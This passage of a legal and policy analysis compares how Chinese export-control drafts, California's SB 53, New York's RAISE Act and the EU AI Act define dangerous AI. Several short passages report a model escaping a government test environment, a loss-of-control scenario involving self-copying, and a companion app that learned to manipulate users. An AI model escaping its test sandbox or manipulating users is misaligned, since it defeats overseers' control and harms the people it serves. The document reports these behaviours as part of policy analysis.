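A treaty on the most dangerous AI would achieve little without China, so China's definitions matter more to the argument from domestic law than another American state's would. No binding Chinese text defines catastrophic AI risk. China's main binding rules on AI depend mostly on what a service does and whom it serves, and don't classify models by computing power or size. In October 2026, however, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that use the same figure of 10^26 operations as California and New York.

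### Binding rules about services

The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest among these texts because it is a statute. Its article on AI, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't define AI, set a threshold or describe a harm. A company could hardly breach it, because the commitments apply to the state.

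The 2023 measures on generative AI services are administrative rules that impose duties directly on companies. They define generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers small models as well as the largest ones. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would cover a start-up's modest public chatbot but not an enormous model that a bank trained for its own analysts. The harms they list mainly concern content, such as incitement to subversion, terrorism and discrimination.

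Rules on human-like interaction services, in force since July 2026, cover products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. A companion app can qualify even if its model is weak. The December 2025 draft required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Those thresholds are easy to check, but they measure reach, so they could miss a model that has few users but could help build a weapon.

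These texts give no casualty figure, although Chinese law uses such figures to grade workplace accidents. The State Council's 2007 regulation grades an accident as "particularly serious" if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million). California's threshold for property damage is some 70 times higher. A factory explosion that killed 30 people and injured nobody would be in the top Chinese grade, but an AI disaster with the same toll would fall short of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have a numerical model for severe harm that they have not extended to AI.

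### Guidance on extreme risks

China's closest equivalent to a definition of catastrophic AI risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework proposes five grades of risk, from low to extremely severe, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. It gives no number of deaths or amount of financial damage for any grade, so two officials could agree on every fact about a system and still grade it differently.

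Under California's SB 53, a developer considers how many people one incident could kill or injure. Under the framework's three factors, by contrast, a moderately capable system could receive a high grade because it runs a national power grid, even if nobody had described a particular accident. This approach suits regulators deciding where to look first, but a prohibition would need a much clearer boundary between the top grade and the one below.

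In the framework's loss-of-control scenario, which is more dramatic than anything in the American statutes, AI might one day make an unexpected leap in capability, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. Investigators could look for some of these events in computer logs, but scientists have no accepted test for self-awareness in a machine, so nobody could prove that the scenario had happened if it required every element. If the elements are only examples, however, acquiring resources and self-copying could become workable legal terms, and self-copying would match one of the red lines that campaigners already propose.

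The scenario is far from the failures that testers observe. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recently broke out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but did not try to break into other organisations' websites. The escape might count as "evading the control" of its user under SB 53, but the model was not competing with humanity for power. An official applying the framework would have to decide whether such an escape is an early form of loss of control or an ordinary security fault.

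China's policy on AI agents, issued in May 2026, also guides companies without making any conduct an offence. A planned mandatory national standard for agent safety could matter more. Chinese law has both recommended and mandatory standards, and companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory one. Standards also tend to specify test procedures, so this one could define an unsafe agent by its test results, which the framework does not attempt.

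### The draft export catalogue

China's catalogue of controlled technologies has two lists. Companies may not export anything on the first and need a licence to export anything on the second. The research centre CSET translated an earlier version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). That version mainly added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

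On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's technology export catalogue. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The remaining additions concern biomedicine and solar power.

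One of the licensing entries covers the core technology of large models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

1. It took at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities are at a "global leading level", meaning the world's top ten.

The core technology of such a model includes its weights, source code and architecture, methods for training it or running it faster, and key checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A company might therefore need a licence to send a foreign partner a training method even if the model never left China.

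The compute test differs slightly from California's. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the Chinese draft, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe it, refers only to floating-point operations. A developer that did most of its training in integer arithmetic could argue that those operations don't count under the Chinese draft. The Chinese test also includes a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, while California's covers only models above that figure, though a real model is unlikely to use exactly that number.

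Press accounts of the draft are less reliable than the lawyers'. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models trained on "important data" and containing at least 2 trillion parameters, as if both conditions had to hold. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists training on important data separately from the three tests, as does Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Under the newspaper's version, a developer could escape the parameter test by keeping important data out of the training set.

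### Counting parameters

For anyone checking compliance, a model's parameter count is easier to verify than its training compute. An inspector who has the model's weights can count the parameters directly, but can't tell from the weights how many operations the developer used to train it. To check compute, the inspector would need the developer's records or a good estimate of the amount of training data.

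But parameter count alone is a poor measure of capability. A model with 2 trillion parameters trained on very little text would meet the test and be almost useless. A much smaller, well-trained model could be far more capable and fall well below the threshold. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) also points out that developers choose the parameter count, so a company could build a model with just under 2 trillion.

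A company might even reduce the parameter count after training. If a developer removed sub-networks containing 5 per cent of the parameters from a mixture-of-experts model with 2.05 trillion, the remaining 1.95 trillion would be below the threshold, though the model might perform almost as well. The ministries could reasonably reply that the smaller version is still core technology of the larger model, but they would then need a rule about how much a company must change a model before it counts as a new one.

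For a mixture-of-experts model, the test could apply to either total or active parameters. ChinaTalk applies it to the total, and the test would have little effect otherwise. By ChinaTalk's count, based on estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. As its name indicates, the last has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If only active parameters counted, it would be at less than a twentieth of the threshold.

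ChinaTalk considers the total parameter count a much better proxy than compute for the strongest Chinese models. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so they build large models that use only a small part of their network at a time. The compute test underrates these models, and the parameter test compensates. Using both tests is a reasonable way to cover different designs, but it also makes the law more likely to cover a large, weak model.

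### A top ten without a named ranking

The third test gives companies much less certainty. According to ChinaTalk, a note in the draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, but does not name any. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the list ends with "or others".

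These rankings often disagree because the organisations use different tests and rating methods. If four of them each ranked models on all five named measures, there would be 20 lists and 200 top-ten places. Many models would appear on several lists, but a model could qualify by coming tenth on just one. ChinaTalk warns that counting worldwide use could cover weaker models. For example, a cheap translation model might handle billions of requests a day without being able to do anything dangerous.

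Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a company can't know when it starts training whether it will need a licence, and may not know even a week before delivery. A model might be tenth on the relevant list when the company signs a contract, then drop to eleventh before the company sends the weights because a rival has released a better one. The company would then no longer need a licence under this test, although neither its model nor the buyer had changed.

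The EU's term "high-impact capabilities" has the same weakness, since it also compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Chinese version is at least more specific, because tenth place is clearer than "match or exceed". Outsiders can also look up a public ranking, but they may find four different answers, and the draft doesn't appear to give any of them priority.

### The three worked models

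The models from the discussion of compute thresholds show how these tests combine. For each one, suppose a company in China holds the weights and wants to send them to a customer abroad.

| Model | At least 10^26 operations? | At least 2 trillion parameters? | World top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No: 3.8 × 10^25 | No: 405 billion | Plausible in 2024, unlikely on performance now |
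| Mixture of experts | No: 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes: 2.4 trillion in total | Depends on the ranking |
| Retailer's fine-tuned model | Yes, if the original training counts: 1.01 × 10^26 | Depends on the base model | Perhaps on a narrow list |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but meets neither numerical test in the Chinese draft. It was among the strongest models when Meta released it, so the ranking test might have covered it at the time. This hardly matters now, because Meta has published the weights and the draft excludes technology already in the public domain.

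The parameter test is the only numerical test that the mixture-of-experts model meets, so a Chinese company would need a licence to export it only because of its size. The example has the same dimensions as a real model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the controls would not apply.

The retailer's model is harder to classify. In California, it might count as a frontier model even though nobody counts as its frontier developer. The Chinese draft largely avoids this problem by controlling the technology instead of classifying the developer. Whoever exports the weights needs the licence, no matter who did most of the training.

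The open base model creates a different difficulty, however, because the public-domain exclusion might cover its weights, which anyone can download and which account for about 98 per cent of the compute. The retailer could store its private changes in a small separate file, known as an adapter, and send only that file to a customer who already had the base model. The customer would then have the complete system, though the retailer had exported the result of only 2 × 10^24 operations. A clear rule would have to specify whether the file counts on its own or together with the model it completes.

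How a company delivers a model can also affect whether it needs a licence. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text of the Ministry of Commerce's answers to questions about the draft. Under these answers, a company isn't exporting the technology if foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model abroad does count as exporting it, though the company may qualify for an automatic licence if the model runs on its own overseas cloud. The retailer could therefore let foreign shoppers use its model without a licence, but might need one to give a foreign subsidiary the weights.

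The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry has not defined this in detail, and that a company can't rely on labelling its product that way. A model small enough for a phone clearly fits, but it is harder to say whether the exemption covers a compressed version of a 2-trillion-parameter model that runs on a workstation.

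### Attack tools, agents and data

Other entries in the draft define technologies by what they can do. The proposed export ban covers AI-driven methods for generating malicious code and automatically changing it to avoid detection. According to Akin, the ban covers a method if it meets specified performance thresholds and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems.

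This wording is more precise than SB 53's undefined "cyberattack" because it names the activity and the targets. It also covers a tool before anyone has used it, so an official could test the tool on a replica of a power company's network. The word "capable" still leaves room for dispute, since a tool might succeed against a replica with old software and fail against a well-maintained one.

A program that finds unknown software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. The draft would therefore require an export licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that reaches certain benchmarks, rather than ban its export outright. Officials would still have to judge the customer and the intended use, which benchmarks can't determine.

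The ban would also cover high-performance agents designed for use in highly sensitive settings, including defence and critical infrastructure, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). This entry seems to address a different danger from the one on malicious code, and a single definition of "dangerous agent" would lose that distinction. For example, exporting an agent that helps run a Chinese power grid could reveal how the grid works, even if the agent was not built to attack anything.

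Some entries rely on exact measures of performance. Companies would need a licence to export a system that detects AI-generated media with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall. Accuracy is the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, and recall is the share of the fakes that it catches. Suppose a system checks 1,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and catches 97 of the fakes while wrongly flagging 10 real videos. Its accuracy is

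(97 + 890) / 1,000 = 98.7 per cent,

but its recall is only 97 per cent, so it doesn't qualify. A different set of videos could easily reverse that result. A numerical test of capability is therefore only as clear as the rules for choosing the test material.

Two more entries define models by their training data. Providers could not export large models that they trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data". According to The Straits Times, the cyberspace regulator defines important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model can fall under these entries even if its training data never leaves China.

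The rule on important data has an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1 per cent important data. If the share is measured in tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data. The developer must also show that the data did not substantially improve research on core technologies in the relevant field, that it has taken the necessary security measures, and that the model doesn't reproduce the data. The percentage is simple to calculate once somebody has labelled the data, but the research condition requires another judgement about what the data contributed. A separate exception covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain.

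None of this defines catastrophic risk. The entries list technologies, uses and data, but don't specify how many people must be in danger. The same ban could cover a tool that could disable one government office for a day and one that could cut off power to 50 million people. This is convenient for export officials because exporters don't have to forecast casualties.

### A draft with immediate effect

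The three tests are still only proposed for licensing, but companies already have to apply them because, since 16 October 2026, anyone exporting a technology in the draft has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce first. This duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which such a duty was announced together with draft additions.

According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes it to a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add cases by notice. Companies must also register exports that had begun before 16 October but were still incomplete. A company still delivering a model to a foreign customer therefore had to check at once whether the model met any of the tests.

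Companies make that judgement themselves. They tell the ministry who they and their customer are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much they expect to earn, so officials learn more about its destination than about how dangerous it is. The EU's notification instead centres on an estimate of a model's compute and how the developer calculated it.

In October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered, then published technology openly and licensed it abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is good evidence that the duty to register didn't stop all exports, but weaker evidence that the definitions are clear, because a cautious company may register a technology without being sure that it has to.

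DeepSeek registered even though, by ChinaTalk's count, it had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, and no Chinese developer had released one that reached 10^26 operations. Unless it registered a new and larger model, DeepSeek must have relied on the ranking test or another entry, or registered as a precaution. So the vaguest part of the definition may already affect what companies do.

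The draft may also have influenced what Chinese companies build and release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. These decisions followed the draft, but they also followed a series of attacks by American AI agents, which gave the companies another reason to be cautious, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the draft.

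The ministries do not appear to have finalised the catalogue since comments closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still called it a draft that month. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the additions as proposed, but it reads as if it was written while the consultation was open, so it adds little evidence that the catalogue was still a draft in December. Meanwhile, companies are legally required to register under definitions that the ministries may still change, and Akin warns that the scope of both the technologies and the activities remains unsettled.

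### What the shared figure is worth

The ministry says it consulted international practice, and the 10^26 figure in its draft probably came from American rules, as it did in SB 53. ChinaTalk traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 order and to the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, a US export control that the American government rescinded that May. China's use of the figure may therefore be weaker evidence than it first appears that rival states can agree on a definition of advanced AI.

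Chinese officials had good reason to study that rule, and a copy of a think tank's translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), is on a Ministry of Commerce server. The translation describes a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Chinese draft also controls unpublished weights and excludes published ones. This similarity suggests that the ministries borrowed from a system of export controls, and it is no evidence that they independently concluded that danger begins at 10^26 operations.

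The catalogue's purpose also complicates the comparison. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say revisions protect national security and prevent core technologies from leaving the country. In 2020 China added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Protecting national security and keeping core technologies in the country can justify the same threshold, but they may require different exceptions.

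Under the draft, weights that are already public fall outside the controls, and open-source releases qualify for automatic licences. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports can proceed on registration. These exceptions make sense if the aim is to protect commercial secrets while encouraging open development, since no secret is left to protect after publication. They would be a serious gap in a ban on dangerous models, because publishing the weights of a model that could help terrorists kill thousands of people would make the danger worse.

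The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is normal in a policy for protecting a technological lead, because an obsolete method has little value. A safety limit that worked this way would have the same problem as California's annual review, because a dangerous model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

ChinaTalk accordingly places the controls on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, and the controls on cyber capabilities among those that mainly protect state security. The division is persuasive, although the ministry gives safety reasons for the AI entries as a whole, citing the risk of losing control of technology and the aim of keeping AI under human control. Restricting weights can serve those aims too, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block a malicious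 user but can't recall weights it has handed over. The exemption for online services is therefore consistent with protecting both intellectual property and safety. The treatment of open models is much harder to explain as a safety measure.

China would also give up very little by accepting the threshold today. ChinaTalk puts the largest training runs for Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Accepting it now therefore wouldn't show that China would still accept it once it constrained Chinese companies.

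That may happen soon. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. If a 10-trillion-parameter model activated the same share of its parameters for each token as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, about 400 billion would be active. It would reach 10^26 operations after training on roughly 42 trillion tokens, close to the 40 trillion assumed in the worked example.

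Chinese, American and European rules all now use training compute, so a negotiator would not have to persuade the Chinese ministries that it is a usable legal measure. But the ministries did not think the compute figure they share with the American rules was enough for their own purposes. They added a parameter test that covers several existing Chinese models, and a ranking test that could cover many more. A treaty that used compute alone would omit the parameter test, which currently covers the largest Chinese models. Using all three tests would make the treaty depend on a ranking that neither side could predict.

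## Whether the definition triggers disclosure or a ban

Vague wording matters much more when a definition determines whether a company may release a product than when it only requires registration or a report. A Chinese company that isn't sure whether the draft export controls cover its technology can register it anyway, because registration costs little. Similarly, a cautious developer that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an event counts as a critical safety incident will report it if the report takes $50,000 of staff time. But if the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a ban covers its new model, which it expects to earn $2 billion, it must either give up that income, even though the model is probably legal, or release the model and risk a court order to withdraw it.

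A vague reporting duty still does some harm, since a developer that reads it narrowly may fail to warn officials. But officials can ask for the information later, and a developer that reports too much loses only a little time. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), explaining that it tolerates more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences are less severe.

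### What each definition sets in motion

| Definition | Main duties | Can it stop a release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, first RAISE Act | Write a safety protocol; put safeguards in place; report incidents | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
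| New York, amended RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | Only if the developer has not registered | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks; secure the model; report incidents | Yes, case by case | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, Article 5 | Refrain from the banned practice | Yes | 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million |

In California, and from 2027 in New York, a large developer may release a model even after concluding that it poses a catastrophic risk, as long as the developer publishes a summary of its assessment and its own framework doesn't promise to withhold such models.

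The amended New York act also imposes some duties on developers whom its main penalty clause does not cover. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but in the New York State Senate's text that clause applies only to large developers. The attorney general could not use it to fine a start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue for failing to report.

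The same act contains one flat prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Officials can apply this rule easily because they only need to check whether the company has filed the statement. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

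The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, under Article 55 of the AI Act. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The definition of systemic risk can therefore lead to a ban on a particular model, but only after officials have examined it.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

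The first RAISE Act is the only enacted American law that banned the release of frontier models on grounds of risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban covered more than product launches. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which was a more serious threat to a company with billions in revenue than a $10 million fine.

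Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and the law firm Cooley both list an annual independent audit among the first act's duties. But the text that Governor Hochul signed required developers only to review their own protocols each year.

The act set casualty and damage thresholds for "critical harm" but did not define "unreasonable risk". In *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), A&O Shearman expected later regulation or litigation to settle what the phrase means. Litigation was more likely, because the act gave no agency the power to write rules.

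A court might have borrowed a test from negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand put as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is due if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Take the invented model with an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, and value each life at $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use. The expected loss is

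0.1 × $13 million = $1.3 million a year.

Under this test, releasing the model without a safeguard that would remove the danger would be unreasonable if the safeguard cost $1 million a year, but not if it cost $5 million. The formula makes "unreasonable" more specific than SB 53's "material", but applying it requires a probability estimate. If estimates differ a hundredfold, the expected loss could be anywhere from $130,000 to $13 million.

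The Toxic Substances Control Act does ban products under this standard, by letting the Environmental Protection Agency prohibit a chemical that presents an unreasonable risk. The agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, an appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the type still in use until 2024. The process was slow, but once the agency bans a substance, every manufacturer knows what is forbidden. New York's law instead left each developer to judge its own model before release, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement afterwards.

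The ban probably took effect, though only for about a week. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect ninety days later, on 19 March 2026. Alston & Bird gave its clients that date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the law as in force from then. On 27 March, Hochul signed the rewrite, which moved the starting date to 1 January 2027 and replaced the article that contained the ban. There is no sign that the attorney general tried to enforce the ban in the meantime.

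### Why New York dropped it

The official record gives only weak support to the explanation that the ban was too vague. In the passage that Berman and Oberfield quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity concerns "broad compliance obligations" and does not mention the ban. She then listed agreed changes, including standardised frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office.

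Industry groups criticized the wording more directly. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, wrote for the trade association NetChoice that standards such as "unreasonable risk" were "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. The AI Alliance, which campaigned on behalf of open-source developers, called the standard "subjective" and argued that a developer that gives its model away can neither foresee nor control what people do with it. Clearer wording would only partly answer this serious objection, because the developer would still lose control of the model.

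The same groups also had reasons to oppose even a clear ban. Hedger argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not its developer, and that the federal government should set the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a joint letter from trade groups that named the bill's "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" as a primary concern. A more exact definition of unreasonable risk would have left that regime in place.

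In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of New York's RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, as Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. SB 53 has no deployment ban, so New York's bill lost its ban, along with the distillation clause and the test based on computing cost. This suggests that Hochul chose a different law as a whole rather than rejecting the ban in particular.

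Hochul said she followed California for consistency, calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). AI companies had been asking for this consistency (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the outcome, although Lapowsky's sources say it had preferred some of New York's original language in negotiations.

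According to Lapowsky, one industry network also spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, and a political action committee ran an advertisement attacking the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, the same week that Hochul's changes became known. An anonymous source guessed that the committee had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, publicly blamed pressure from "Big Tech and VC bullies", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and the timing alone can't prove him right.

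The later negotiations are further evidence that vagueness was not the main reason. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and secured an office with broader authority than California's. The final act lets that office make rules, so the legislature could have kept the ban and told the office to define unreasonable risk. None of these accounts mentions legislators trying this. The rewrite also adopted California's undefined term "material" risk, which is at least as vague as "unreasonable" risk.

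Alignment with California, under pressure from industry, is therefore the best-supported explanation, though complaints about wording may have helped. The episode doesn't prove that a ban on frontier models is impossible to define. It doesn't prove the opposite either, because no court or agency ever applied the ban to a model.

### A European ban, element by element

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned eight AI practices since 2 February 2025, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Its ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), takes fewer than 100 words. The Commission explained all eight bans in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding document of about 140 pages that it published two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines break the ban on manipulation into conditions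 that must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
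4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In an easy case, a fraudster clones a young man's voice, phones his grandmother and persuades her to transfer €20,000. The fraudster uses an AI system, the voice is deceptive, the grandmother would not have paid a stranger, and she loses much of her savings.

A companion app is a harder case because the manipulation may be unintended. Suppose that its developer trained it to keep conversations going, and it learned to tell users that it will be lonely if they leave. One user stays up talking to it most nights and loses his job after four months. The app could still count as "purposefully manipulative" even though nobody at the company intended this. The Commission considers in its guidelines that a system can use manipulative techniques that no human intended, for example because it learned them from its training data or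 from people giving manipulative responses better ratings. The act itself also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour.

An official would then have to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, since the act does not ban lawful advertising. To interpret "material distortion", the Commission draws on the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which uses a similar phrase and bases its test on how a practice affects an average consumer. National courts have applied that directive for many years, so the term already had some legal meaning when the act adopted it.

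The remaining question is whether the harm was great enough. No single late night did the user much damage, but the guidelines include cumulative effects. They also cover how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. The company could still argue that he slept badly before he installed the app. If the app had only persuaded him to buy a €30 subscription, the harm would almost certainly be too small.

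The EU's ban uses "materially", "appreciably", "reasonably likely" and "significant", which is more words of degree than New York's had. The EU still attached its highest AI fines to it. A legislature can therefore enact a ban that uses vague terms, but this one needed long official guidelines and support from an older body of law. Companies also had six months with the guidelines before they could be fined, starting in August 2025.

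### Enforcement, and the bans of December 2026

No authority appears to have published a fine under Article 5. National authorities enforce the bans, and several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing theirs. Regulators have acted against similar products under other laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million for breaching data protection law. The conduct took place before Article 5 applied, so the case doesn't show that the authority thought the ban unusable.

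In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because Article 5 of the AI Act did not then ban such images. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, so there has been little time to enforce it.

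These bans are easier to apply than the one on manipulation because investigators can examine the image itself instead of reconstructing what happened in somebody's mind. EU criminal law has also defined child sexual abuse material since 2011, and that definition includes realistic images of children who don't exist. Intimate images of adults are harder to judge because their legality may depend on whether the person consented, which the image itself doesn't show.

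Many general-purpose image generators could produce forbidden pictures if their developers removed the filters, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover tools that people use for advertising and film. Legislators can avoid this by basing the ban on what a system is for, how people use it or whether it has reasonable safeguards, and each of these tests leaves the underlying ability legal.

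### From banned uses to banned capabilities

The European bans are good evidence that a red line on a use of AI can work as a legal term, at least where older law supplies some of the meaning, as consumer law did for manipulation and criminal law did for images of child abuse. No comparable body of decisions exists on whether an AI model can copy itself or help design a pathogen.

Article 5 offers one precedent for acting early, because it covers placing a system on the market and harm that is only "reasonably likely", so officials need not wait for a victim. But they would still be judging a particular product with a known purpose and audience. When they judge a capability, the test result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model helps with 2 of 100 dangerous requests when its safeguards are on and 60 of 100 when testers remove them. A ban on providing such help would normally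 be applied using the first figure, while a ban on the capability would have to use the second, which better testers might raise to 80.

Complying with a ban on a capability can also mean giving up more. The maker of the companion app can stop the app from pleading with users and keep selling it, but a developer whose model has a forbidden capability may have to abandon the whole model, including its harmless uses, unless it can remove the capability reliably. Mistakes about what the ban covers therefore have larger consequences, which strengthens the case for having an agency decide before release, as the Environmental Protection Agency does with chemicals.

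The European bans also begin too late for some of the red lines that campaigners want. The AI Act exempts research before release, so Article 5 could not stop a company from building a superintelligent system in its own laboratory. The act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could use AI to manipulate a foreign population as part of a military operation without breaking the EU's ban on manipulation.

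## Turning a domestic definition into a treaty clause

A negotiator looking for ready-made treaty wording would probably start with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because three American states have adopted it and it is easy to divide into parts. The table lists each element of the definition, taken from the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, and shows whether countries could use it unchanged in a treaty.

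| Element of SB 53's definition | Result | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Rewrite | A stated probability, or a body that decides |
| "Frontier developer" | Fails | A duty on states that covers companies and public bodies |
| "Development, storage, use, or deployment" | Carries over | Nothing more |
| "Frontier model" | Carries over | Counting rules and a way to change the threshold |
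| "Materially contribute" | Rewrite | A test of causation independent of American case law |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Carries over | A definition of serious injury |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | Rewrite | A currency unit, a date and a valuation method |
| "Single incident" | Rewrite | A rule for linked events |
| Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction | Carries over in part | A stated kind of expert, and definitions of the weapons |
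| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Rewrite | A description of the conduct |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Fails | A list of acts in place of crimes |
| "Evading the control" of developer or user | Rewrite | A description of control |
| Exclusion for public information | Rewrite | A rule on where, and to whom, it must be public |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | Fails | The same exception for every party, or none |
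| Exclusion for harm mainly due to other software | Carries over | Nothing more |
| Exclusion for lost equity | Carries over | Nothing more |

Three of the sixteen elements fail outright, and neither of the well-known numbers is among them.

### Casualties, money and crimes

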